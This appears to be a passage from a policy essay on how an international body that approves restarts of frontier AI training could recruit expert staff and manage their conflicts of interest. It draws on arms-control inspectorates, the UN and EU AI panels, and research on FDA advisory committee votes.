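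Confidentiality duties are harder to deal with because they continue after the job ends. A former engineer can apply general skill to any developer's file. But if the file comes from the engineer's old employer, the most useful thing to tell colleagues might be that it leaves out a particular internal test, and the duty may forbid disclosing that. OpenAI once went further and asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in 2024 after Vox reported it. Governments could write into the treaty that no contract prevents anyone from giving information to the body, or the body could refuse to open a developer's file until the developer had released its former staff from such duties.

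Some posts are closed to people because of their nationality. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but its ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and its highest usually requires ten. An AISI advert for a research post on chemical and biological risks, reproduced on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* page, described the highest clearance as "largely restricted to UK nationals". An international body would need its own vetting because it couldn't rely on one country's, and the United States and China would both have to accept the results before letting its staff see their developers' secrets.

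### People who leave anyway

Several researchers left developers in 2026 even though staying would probably have paid better. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train models, which is close to the experience the body would lack. When he resigned, Anthropic was preparing for a share listing that might value it at almost $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

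Joe Benton's case is even closer to what the body would ask people to do. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he left because governments will not find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. A body with the power to refuse a restart would offer someone with his motives much more than METR can.

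But most worried employees have stayed. Two of Anthropic's research leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs. Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Benton heard from colleagues who felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development, but signing didn't require them to resign. If one in a hundred signatories joined the body, it would gain about 13 recruits, though only some would have experience training frontier models.

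In October, Bengio (2026) appealed directly to these people in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model, but he conceded that those who stay have "access to vastly more information and resources" with which to do good. For a safety researcher, this access may be a better reason to stay than the money, since someone who leaves to work on public models may soon know less about the systems that matter most. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, was also recruiting the people the body would try to hire.

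The departures show that money is not decisive for everyone, but they also show that the people likely to join are those who resigned in protest. They would know what to look for in a file, but any developer whose request they rejected would call them hostile. The body would do better to recruit some engineers who left for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a wish to live elsewhere, but pay matters more to them.

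### What a halt would do to the supply

All this evidence comes from a period when frontier training was speeding up. A halt would remove several reasons to stay with a developer. Researchers could no longer train frontier models there, and worried researchers could no longer argue that leaving would hand the work to someone less careful. Bengio's concession would also lose much of its force, because the body could see files from every developer, while an employee sees only one company's.

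Leaving would also become cheaper. An engineer due to receive $1 million of shares a year for four more years would give up $4 million by leaving today, and $1 million if the halt cut the share price by three-quarters. But the fall would give everyone who kept shares a strong interest in a restart, since the panel's approval might raise the price again. The rule that recruits must sell their shares would therefore matter more during a halt than before it, and it would be more painful because they would be selling after the price had fallen.

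A developer that expected to restart training in eighteen months might keep its training team together by paying the engineers well to work on products or smaller models until then. If the halt looked likely to last ten years, it would probably let many of them go, and they would find work in finance, robotics or other parts of the software industry. The body should therefore recruit in the first year or so, while the engineers' knowledge is fresh and many are unsure what to do next.

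### Borrowed inspectors and fixed terms

Instead of hiring specialists for good, the body could borrow them or employ them for a limited time. Arms-control bodies have tried both.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Few people outside national weapons programmes knew what work on such weapons looked like, so governments lent most of the inspectors and went on paying them. This gave UNSCOM skilled specialists, who noticed, for example, that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In 1995 their questions pushed Iraq to admit that it had run a biological weapons programme, after four years of denying it.

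The arrangement also left inspectors answering to two authorities. Iraq had long called them spies, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, and UNSCOM never went back. Even accurate findings were of little use once people believed the inspectors had been working for someone else.

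The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. The change meant losing experience, because many of UNSCOM's veterans did not come back. Some of them complained that the new inspectors knew too little about weapons. UNMOVIC made up part of the loss with training courses and a roster of people who kept their ordinary jobs until it called them.

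UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC's inspectors were therefore skilled enough to answer the main question correctly, although they had UNSCOM's archive and some of its former staff. Their independence did not persuade the United States, whose decision mattered most and which invaded anyway.

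The AI body would most obviously borrow engineers from the developers, but an engineer paid by the applicant is in a worse position than UNSCOM's inspectors were. Borrowing from AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, would avoid that problem but bring back UNSCOM's, since Beijing would have good reason to distrust an American official reading a Chinese developer's file. UNMOVIC addressed UNSCOM's problem by putting everyone on the international payroll. If the AI body did the same, the developers would no longer pay its engineers, but the engineers may still be thinking about their next employer.

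The OPCW, which has policed the ban on chemical weapons since 1997, limits most professional staff to about seven years. The limit stops people from building careers by pleasing the director, opens posts to more countries and brings in people with recent experience of laboratories and industry. But the organisation also loses knowledge as staff leave. If everyone stays for the full term, one person in seven leaves each year and the average employee has served only three and a half years. When the OPCW had to dismantle Syria's chemical arsenal at short notice in 2013, its governing council authorised it to rehire inspectors whose terms had ended.

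Fast turnover suits AI better than chemistry in one respect, because knowledge of how to train models goes out of date within a year or two. But an AI engineer who leaves after seven years will find the best-paid jobs at the developers whose files they have just reviewed. A cooling-off period, in which the body keeps paying engineers' salaries for a year while they stay away from developers, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. With twelve engineers on seven-year terms, fewer than two would leave each year, so at $200,000 each this would cost about $340,000 annually. During a long halt, the term limit would push out engineers with frontier experience when nobody was left to replace them, so the body would need the power to keep them on, as the OPCW found in Syria.

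## How do today's AI panels handle ties to developers?

A cooling-off period covers the job an engineer may want after leaving the body, but the body would also need a rule about the ties people keep while they serve. Two panels that took office in 2026 have opposite rules. The UN lets company employees serve on its scientific panel but requires members to disclose their interests. The European Union excludes from its panel anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Both panels only advise, so neither rule has been tested under the pressure that a restart decision would bring.

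### Disclosure at the UN

The resolution that created the UN panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and to keep doing so after appointment. No particular conflict disqualifies a candidate. The only employer whose staff the resolution excludes is the UN, and at most two members may share an affiliation. Read literally, the resolution would have allowed a panel made up entirely of developers' employees, two from each of twenty companies.

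The resolution doesn't name anyone to enforce the duty. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely agreed the panel needed protection from big technology companies. They settled for a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed operating principles. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets the policy on conflicts of interest. But the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and apply them to their colleagues and to each other.

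Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the appointments, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that this process included assessing each declaration before nomination and agreeing on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. He considers it a good example of how to handle conflicts. It may have been, but without seeing the declarations, the public can't tell which members must stand aside or from what.

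A conflicted member of this panel can do only limited damage. The panel writes an annual report that must not prescribe policy, and shorter briefs on topics it chooses. The UN's *FAQ* says that the panel is not a regulator and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. A member with a tie to Meta might soften a paragraph about Meta, but the other 39 members could object. The same member's vote on a restart panel could be worth billions of dollars to their employer.

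### Exclusion in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts on the EU panel that supports the bloc's AI Office, for renewable two-year terms. During the term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, where this could affect their independence. Experts must also declare any other interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations with the experts' CVs.

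"Provider" covers far more than the frontier developers. Under the EU's AI law, it includes any company, public body or university that develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. Without the condition about independence, the ban on contracts might disqualify a professor over a paid chatbot subscription. But the condition also requires someone to decide which contracts affect independence.

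The AI Office is mainly responsible for that. It runs the secretariat with the Commission's research centre, manages conflicts of interest and may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. Replacements come from a reserve list of qualified applicants. Responsibility is much clearer than at the UN, but the regulator polices the experts who advise it. If a restart body copied this arrangement, its technical staff might decide whether the panel members who judge their work are independent. Giving those decisions to a separate ethics office would avoid this conflict.

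Exclusion also protects decisions in court. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel were not objectively impartial. It cited a March 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence, because an expert whom the regulator consulted was also working on a rival product. A developer whose restart request failed would have the same grounds for a challenge if a competitor's engineer had taken part in the decision.

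The ban covers jobs and contracts during the term but not shares or past employment, which leaves a large gap. An engineer could leave a developer on Friday, keep $5 million of its shares and apply on Monday. The engineer would have to declare the shares, and the AI Office could object under the general duty of independence, but no fixed rule determines whether the engineer could serve.

It is also unclear whether the rule excludes staff of evaluation groups. METR worked at Anthropic without pay, but the arrangements for model access and redaction imply some agreement between the two organisations. The ban covers an expert's own contracts, not their employer's, so on a literal reading METR's staff could serve unless they had personally signed an agreement with a developer. A stricter reading would exclude nearly everyone who has examined a frontier model from outside, the people a restart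 panel would most want.

### What the EU panel may do

The European Commission (2025) asked applicants for the panel to help it evaluate models' capabilities and to advise on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" on its own initiative, formally warning the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members, which would be 31 votes on a full panel. The Commission then decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model or order the company to act.

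Getting confidential evidence is harder. The expert who leads a task, the rapporteur, can request a company's information only if a third of the panel supports it. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the Commission obtains the material, only the rapporteur and the other experts assigned to the task may see it. The rules provide for two such experts, so an alert that needs 31 votes might be based on evidence that only three people have read.

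A tie to a developer therefore matters more in a reader than in a voter, because one compromised reader in three can shape what everyone else believes about the evidence, while one compromised voter in sixty can rarely change a result. Developers would press a restart body to keep the number of readers small too, for fear of leaks. The strictest conflict-of-interest rules should apply to whoever reads the file, even if that person never votes.

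### How many UN members would the EU rule exclude?

The biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* let us apply the EU panel's rule to the UN panel's members. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the EU regulation, not an official ruling.

| UN panel member | Current tie to a company or model builder | Could they serve under the EU ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | No |
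| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta | No |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | No |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce, also a Stanford professor | No |
| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief scientist of Multiverse Computing | No |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank | Only if Sberbank offers no AI in the EU |
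| Leslie Teo | Leads work on SEA-LION, an open language model from AI Singapore | Only if AI Singapore is not a provider |
| Tuka Alhanai, Awa Bousso Dramé, Vukosi Marivate, Piotr Sankowski | Founded or run smaller technology firms | Depends on the firm and on their present role |

At least five of the forty members, and perhaps as many as eleven, would have to give up either their job or their seat. Oweke counts only the first four in the table, as employees of big American technology companies, and notes that some of these companies are accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. According to their biographies, none of the forty works for OpenAI or Anthropic. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic, so an employee of one of these investors who is paid partly in shares may profit from a developer they have never worked for.

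The UN doesn't seem to have gained much frontier experience in return. None of the biographies mentions training a frontier model, though at two or three sentences each they leave a lot out. Nickel's comes closest, since he leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. Tadesse's lab applies AI to problems such as those non-profits work on. That experience is useful for a report on AI's benefits but wouldn't help anyone check a developer's forecast. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* invited people from fields as far apart as robotics and international law to apply for an unpaid post. Letting insiders apply won't bring in the few who can judge a forecast unless whoever chooses the panel looks for them.

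### Company staff as witnesses

The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned and Bengio chaired, takes a third approach. Company staff can supply evidence and comment on drafts, but they don't control the text. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the Chair had the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The January 2025 edition listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) adds that the report can record dissenting views when experts disagree.

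A restart panel could use this arrangement. The applicant's engineers would explain their forecast, answer questions and leave before the panel deliberated. Engineers from other developers could answer general questions about training without seeing the applicant's file. The panel would get frontier knowledge without giving insiders a vote, but it would still need a few members or technical staff who could tell a good answer from an evasive one.

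The arrangement also places a lot of trust in one person. Kahl examined how British institutions checked Bengio's overlapping roles. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract without competition for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, because the report's writers needed to answer to the report's Chair. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, the minister confirmed only that the assessment existed.

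Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British fund for safety research with money from government, industry and philanthropy. The fund then awarded his nonprofit, LawZero, up to £697,756 over 21 months. A minister told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing individual grants, but did not answer a question about members' declarations and recusals. Kahl raises these points as questions for the institutions, not as accusations against Bengio. Each institution may have checked its own decision properly without considering all his roles together. Bengio also sits on the EU panel, according to Kahl, so even a ban on company ties does not exclude someone with many other commitments.

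Having the same expert on several bodies also makes it harder to tell whether their conclusions are independent. If a UN report, a British-backed report and an EU opinion all reach the same conclusion, a restart panel might count them as three independent judgements even though one person helped to shape all of them.

### What the UN's critics object to

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made the most detailed criticism of the UN panel, a week after its first report came out. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth), but it hadn't disclosed the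 amounts, any conditions or how much of the support came in kind. The researchers added that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Tucker and colleagues compared the AI panel with older expert committees. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also want pooled funding, so that no single government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

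Publishing the remedies for conflicts of interest is also practical. The UK government lists the outside roles of Ian Hogarth, the venture capitalist who chairs Britain's AISI, and the measures he agreed with the department's top official to manage them. A restart panel could do the same for each member, so that a developer or rival government could object to a conflict before the vote rather than discover it afterwards.

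Tucker and colleagues' second objection would still apply even if company staff were completely banned. The UN report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about AI's abilities relied heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One example was an estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. If the estimate came from METR, which publishes the best-known one of this kind, then these critics consider METR too close to developers even though its staff don't work for them.

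Experts convened in 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School concluded that scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but that relying on it excludes the newest data, which companies hold privately (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A restart panel would have to use a developer's data, because the half-trained model belongs to a developer. The most it could do is state which results its technical staff had reproduced.

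In September, a second controversy concerned donors rather than employers. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Its general position, set out in the FAQ, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. This is less convincing because outsiders cannot read the disclosures.

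A donor tie is less direct than a job. The donor funds a developer and, separately, an expert's institution, and the expert may never deal with the developer. It matters what the donor received from the developer in return. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and received no shares. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and acquired a stake. Both were among LawZero's first funders. But Tallinn has also campaigned for slower AI development. His stated beliefs conflict with his financial interest, so it isn't obvious that an expert who wanted to please him would vote for a restart.

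The UN has also made its position harder to defend. In July, its telecommunications agency convened a separate AI commission, co-chaired by Salesforce's chief executive and with Amazon's chief executive as a member, according to Common Dreams. The commission doesn't assess evidence for the scientific panel, but Salesforce's chief scientist now sits on one UN-backed group while its chief executive co-chairs another.

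### Ties that the rules rarely cover

Research grants are probably the most common of these ties. ICCL argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that this makes conflicts on a panel impossible to manage. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) therefore asked the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Applied strictly, that standard could disqualify a whole university department because one of its labs took a developer's money. A more workable rule would exclude anyone whose salary or research team currently depends on a developer, and require everyone else to declare grants from the past few years.

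Developers also give researchers non-financial support, such as free use of their models, computing power or early access to unreleased systems. A researcher whose upcoming papers depend on that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it pays them nothing. The restart body could weaken this tie by giving experts access through its own powers, so that no developer could withdraw it as a punishment.

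Past employment can bias people for or against their former employer. An engineer may trust old colleagues too readily, or may have left after a bitter argument and want to see them fail. Three years away will weaken friendships and grudges, but the engineer's knowledge of frontier training will fade as well. A ban of perhaps two years on reviewing the former employer's files would still let the engineer work on other developers' files. But if only three or four developers apply, the ban could exclude the engineer from a large share of the panel's work.

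Hopes of a future job are harder to detect because there may be nothing to declare. The METR evaluator who turned down Anthropic had an offer to disclose, but a panel member may only be hoping for one. Many governments check the jobs that senior people take after leaving office. When Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, wanted to become an adviser to Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information, but admitted that it was hard to show that everything he had known was out of date. A restart panel should have a cooling-off period and also require members to report any approach from a developer within days.

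Unlike financial ties, public commitments may have no connection with money. Bengio signed the Superintelligence Statement, and someone who had publicly called a halt foolish would have an equally clear record on the other side. Both would pass a test based on employment. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its panel is.

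Critics have seen two slants in the UN panel's report, one towards the concerns of AI safety researchers and one that suits developers, and the conflict-of-interest forms would explain neither. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems cause, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted an account of how the panel had chosen its priorities. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thought the report was too lenient on companies because its definition of AI left out the people who develop and train the models.

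Excluding everyone with a public opinion would be a mistake. It would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about the question, including the hundreds of scientists who signed October's letter, and favour those who had kept their opinions to themselves. Courts have a more useful rule, which allows a judge to hold general views about the law but not to announce the verdict before hearing the case. By that standard, someone who had signed the Superintelligence Statement could serve, because it calls for a prohibition only until certain conditions are met, and a signatory could honestly find that they had been. Someone who had promised never to approve a frontier training run could not serve, and neither could someone who had publicly demanded that the applicant's run go ahead.

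## Do ties to industry change how experts vote?

Whether a panel should exclude experts with ties to developers depends on how much those ties change their votes. Researchers have measured this well in a close parallel, the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the FDA decides on a difficult drug, it often asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote. Many of these experts have advised the company that makes the drug (the sponsor), own shares in it, or have similar ties to its competitors. The FDA publishes meeting transcripts, so researchers can compare thousands of votes with the voters' declared ties.

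Most studies have found that ties to industry bias experts' votes slightly or not at all, though one large study found a much bigger bias among experts who sit on a sponsor's advisory board.

### Thousands of votes on medicines

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. Seventy-six meetings included a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug that the researchers could analyse. They compared voters with and without ties at the same meeting, so that broad support for a good drug would not be mistaken for bias. Voters with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to favour the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%).

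The bias came from voters with ties to the sponsor's competitors, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug even though they had a financial reason to vote against it. Voters with ties to the sponsor seemed less favourable than their colleagues, but that comparison could use only 11 meetings, and the result was compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may indicate a friendlier attitude to the whole industry. The FDA instead concluded that members tend to vote against their own financial interests.

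Removing everyone with a tie to industry would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result.

The FDA then paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. The extra likelihood of a favourable vote fell to 7%, which could easily be chance. Removing voters with ties would have changed 7 of 139 results, but six of those changes only created or broke an even split. The seventh was to a 9–6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for certain young children.

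*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter used a logit model to estimate how each kind of tie changed the odds of a vote for the sponsor (the company whose product was under review), adjusting for other factors. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, a difference that could be due to chance. For members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, it was 4.97.

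The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) expresses the same results as probabilities. Members in general had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. The chance was 63% for members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, and 84% for those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory board.

This is weak evidence for a restart body that an expert who advises four developers is safer than an expert who advises one. Pham-Kanter's p-values imply that the true ratio for members with mixed ties could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes 1.49. By the same rough arithmetic, if both kinds of tie had the same effect, a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. Her failure to detect bias among members with mixed ties therefore doesn't show that there was none. The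 advisory-board ratio is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15, though even 1.6 would be a real bias.

Pham-Kanter also disagrees with Lurie's team about which ties matter, even though her data include the years they studied. Lurie's team found the bias among people with ties to competitors, but Pham-Kanter found none in that group. Her result deserves more weight because her sample is much larger, but it isn't conclusive. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

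### The vote on Vioxx and Bextra

One FDA committee faced a decision much like a restart decision. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients taking a placebo. Pfizer was still selling two drugs of the same type, Celebrex and Bextra. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 experts whether Pfizer's drugs should stay on sale and whether Vioxx should return.

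The committee agreed that all three drugs endangered the heart but voted in favor of all three. A week later, The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 members had worked for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis. Novartis was applying to sell a similar drug. California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* gives the full tallies, and CBS News gives the Bextra and Vioxx votes with and without those ten members.

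| Question | All 32 members | Ten with ties | Other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Celebrex stay on sale? | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Should Bextra stay on sale? | 17–13, two abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstentions |
| Should Vioxx return? | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten members who had ties to industry, the committee would have voted to withdraw Bextra and keep Vioxx off the market. Those ten cast 90% of their votes on the two drugs in favour of allowing sales, compared with 36% for the other members.

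The FDA replied that it had screened the members under its usual ethics rules, according to the NZ Herald. But those rules required members to disclose the type and size of their interests only at meetings about specific products, and Lurie and colleagues note that the FDA had classified this as a general meeting. A restart panel's disclosure rules should therefore depend on who stands to gain from the vote, however the body classifies the meeting.

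The ten members' ties may not explain their votes. Companies hire experts who know their drugs, and some may have thought well of the drugs before being paid. Daniel Troy, a former FDA general counsel, said the suspicion "buys into an overly conspiratorial view of the world" (quoted in California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*). But the gap between 90% and 36% is far larger than any found in the studies of ordinary meetings, and it appeared when the evidence was disputed and the vote was close.

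It also shows that ties to competitors should worry a restart panel more when it is deciding on a general rule than when it is deciding on one company's run. Merck, Pfizer and Novartis all wanted doctors to keep prescribing this type of drug, so a member with ties to all three would still have had a reason to vote yes. Developers would be in a similar position if the panel were deciding whether to allow a whole category of frontier training. Every one of them could benefit, so a member's ties to several developers would add up. If only one company's run were at stake, its rivals would gain from a refusal, and those ties might balance out.

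The FDA did not follow the vote on Bextra. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, two of its senior officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), recommended asking Pfizer to withdraw the drug. They also wanted a new review, including another committee meeting, before Vioxx could return. Pfizer suspended sales of Bextra on 7 April, according to CNN/Money's *FDA statement on Pfizer recall* (2005), and Merck never brought Vioxx back. The officials' case against Bextra rested partly on rare but life-threatening skin reactions, so this does not prove that the ten were wrong about the heart risks. But it shows the value of salaried staff who can reach their own view after a committee has voted. If a restart panel's vote were final, its technical staff could not correct it in this way.

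### What exclusion costs

A small bias might be worth tolerating if the people who have it know more. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta scored 124 committee members on their publications, citations and years of experience for another FDA-commissioned study, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (2007). Members who had needed a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a conflict, averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, and the rest averaged 0.31. The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 people who were at least as expert on paper, but many would have needed waivers too, and nobody asked whether any of the 70 would serve.

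They also found almost no relationship between a member's expertise and the value of their conflict of interest, which was typically about $14,500. This suggests that the FDA could have turned away the people with the largest stakes without losing its best experts. A restart body could also limit the value of members' stakes, but few current or recent developer employees would qualify because their shares may be worth millions.

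In *Conflicted scientists*, McComas and colleagues (2005) call the underlying problem the "shared pool" dilemma, in which the regulator and the industry want the same scientists. Many of the FDA advisers they surveyed seemed less troubled by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest than by colleagues who lacked expertise.

In 2007, Congress limited the number of waivers for experts with conflicts of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members' average expertise then dropped sharply. Votes for approval went up, the opposite of what the law's supporters had wanted, possibly because less expert members found it harder to spot the weaknesses in a sponsor's case. If the same happened on a restart panel, a rule meant to prevent reckless approvals could lead to more of them.

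Cooper and Golec also show that the result depends on how a tie is defined. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely under a broader one.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) found that members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. The report uses the FDA's decision as a rough measure of the right answer, but this is a poor measure because the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides. The report's publisher also had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers, which reviewed its reports. *Experts and Financial Ties* (Kyle and Camara) tried to separate skill from bias with a statistical model of voting. It found that members with ties to industry were more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, but that removing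 the ties would have had only a small effect on how they voted.

The FDA now manages mostly without waivers. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 17 recent meetings of the committees on opioid painkillers. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. Its cancer committee needed 24 over roughly the same period. The FDA can look for replacements in every American medical school, but a restart body would have only a few hundred outsiders to choose from.

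### What happens when advisers declare their interests

The UN's AI panel relies on disclosure instead of exclusion, on the theory that people can allow for a bias they know about. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this theory. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

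Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high guesses suggested about $20, and about $24 when the guessers knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who have declared an interest may feel that the listener has had fair warning, and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect the listener to apply. The guessers did discount the advice, but not enough to correct for the exaggeration.

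Later work supports only part of this. Sah (2019) successfully replicated a follow-up study, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Like them, Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. It neither made their guesses worse nor led them to discount the advice more.

The experiments also lacked most of what restrains a real expert. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) objects that the advisers faced no other pressures, so exaggerating had almost no consequences for them. A panel member who misreads a forecast has to defend that reading to colleagues who have seen the same file, and may want to work in the field for another twenty years. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure can also lead people to give up a conflict of interest. A panel candidate who has to publish a shareholding, for example,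 can sell it first. The applicant's engineers cannot stop working for the applicant before they testify, so the original experiment is a closer guide to their behavior.

A restart body should therefore require disclosure well before it appoints anyone, while candidates can still remove any conflicts. FDA committees read out a list of interests at the start of the meeting, when it was too late to remove them.

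### Industry engineers and the ozone layer

People with ties to industry have sometimes pushed a panel towards stricter rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty's technical committees advised on how quickly each industry could do without these chemicals, and recruited many members from the companies that used them.

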